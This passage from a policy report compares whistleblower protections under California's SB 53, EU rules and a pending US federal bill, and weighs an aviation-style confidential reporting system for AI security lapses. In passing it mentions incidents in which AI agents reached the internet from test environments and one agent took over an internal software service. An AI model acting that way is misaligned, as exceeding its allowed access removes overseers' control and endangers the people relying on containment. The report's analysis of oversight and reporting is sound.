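| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
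| EU whistleblower rules, which have covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and some others | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal officials, Congress or a manager |

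Protection under SB 53 is hard to qualify for. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring were reporting to people the act allows. To be protected, they would also have needed a job the act covers and reasonable cause to believe either that the danger was that large or that OpenAI was breaking the act. SB 53 would not have protected them for talking to The New York Times.

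Contractors have less protection than employees when they report a weakness. About 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models while the biology filters were off, and any of them might have noticed, but none would have counted as an employee under SB 53. The staff of Irregular, which ran the environment in which Anthropic's models reached the internet, wouldn't have counted either. An older California law also protects employees who report illegal conduct, but a missing filter may not be illegal.

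SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel for the employees it covers. The company must give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates, and must normally tell its directors about the reports every quarter. This addresses the problem of firms ignoring reports more directly than a ban on retaliation does, because directors can't later say that nobody told them.

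European law covers more people, and it allows them to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to provide adequate cybersecurity for them, so poor protection of model weights could count as a breach. An engineer in San Francisco can send a confidential report to the EU's AI Office, but European employment law would probably do little for her if her employer then dismissed her.

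The federal bill would come closest to covering security weaknesses themselves. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect reports of lapses that might let someone steal AI technology, even if they broke no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

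Other federal proposals cover reports by companies rather than employees. In *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. A draft House bill would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) note that the draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. It could weaken SB 53, depending on its final wording. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear what form their AI policy will take.

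None of the American measures protects an employee who takes a security concern to a journalist. There are good reasons for caution, since journalists cannot fix a flaw and publishing it can alert attackers. But most of what the public knows about ignored warnings at OpenAI came from employees who took the risk of talking to journalists.

### Would aviation's system work for AI?

Some of the aviation system would transfer easily. AI companies need a way to learn from one another's near misses, as airlines did. If a neutral body had circulated a warning when OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026, Anthropic might have checked its own tests then instead of in July.

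Anonymity would be much harder to preserve in AI security than in aviation. Airline pilots alone sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026, and a pilot who describes a misread chart could be any of thousands of people. Suppose five AI companies each have 40 people working on security tests. A report that mentions only "a frontier AI company" could have come from any of 200 people. If it describes an agent taking over an internal software service, managers at the company will recognize the event, narrowing the possible authors to 40. If it also describes the alert that staff received that night, perhaps four people could have written it. Analysts could delete these details, but other companies would need many of them to look for the same fault.

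Security reports are also more dangerous to publish than reports of most pilots' mistakes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, NASA's reporting system received more reports about aviation security. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes these as so sensitive that NASA planned a separate channel for them. A reporting system for AI would probably need to treat reports as sensitive from the start, with security-cleared staff who kept the full reports private and published only general lessons. Unless the danger was urgent, they could wait to describe a weakness until two or three companies had reported the same kind.

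The body would also have trouble finding staff. NASA can draw on many retired pilots and controllers, but few people understand how frontier AI companies work internally, and many of them still work for one or own shares in one.

Aviation's main incentive for reporting would not carry over to AI engineers. Pilots report partly because the FAA then waives a licence suspension they could otherwise face, but AI engineers have no licence to lose. They have more reason to fear their employer, who can dismiss them, give them worse work or pass them over for promotion, and no waiver from a regulator would prevent that. They would instead need a ban on retaliation that works even when the employer can guess who wrote the report. Companies would need a different incentive, such as leniency.

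An internal programme would be easier to start, because a company wouldn't have to wait for Congress. NASA warns that in such closed systems, fear of liability can distort an investigation, and a company may suppress findings that make it look bad or help its competitors. Many airlines reduce these problems by sending their internal reports on to NASA. AI companies could send theirs to an independent body and let employees send it copies directly, so that a manager who buried a report would know that someone else had it.
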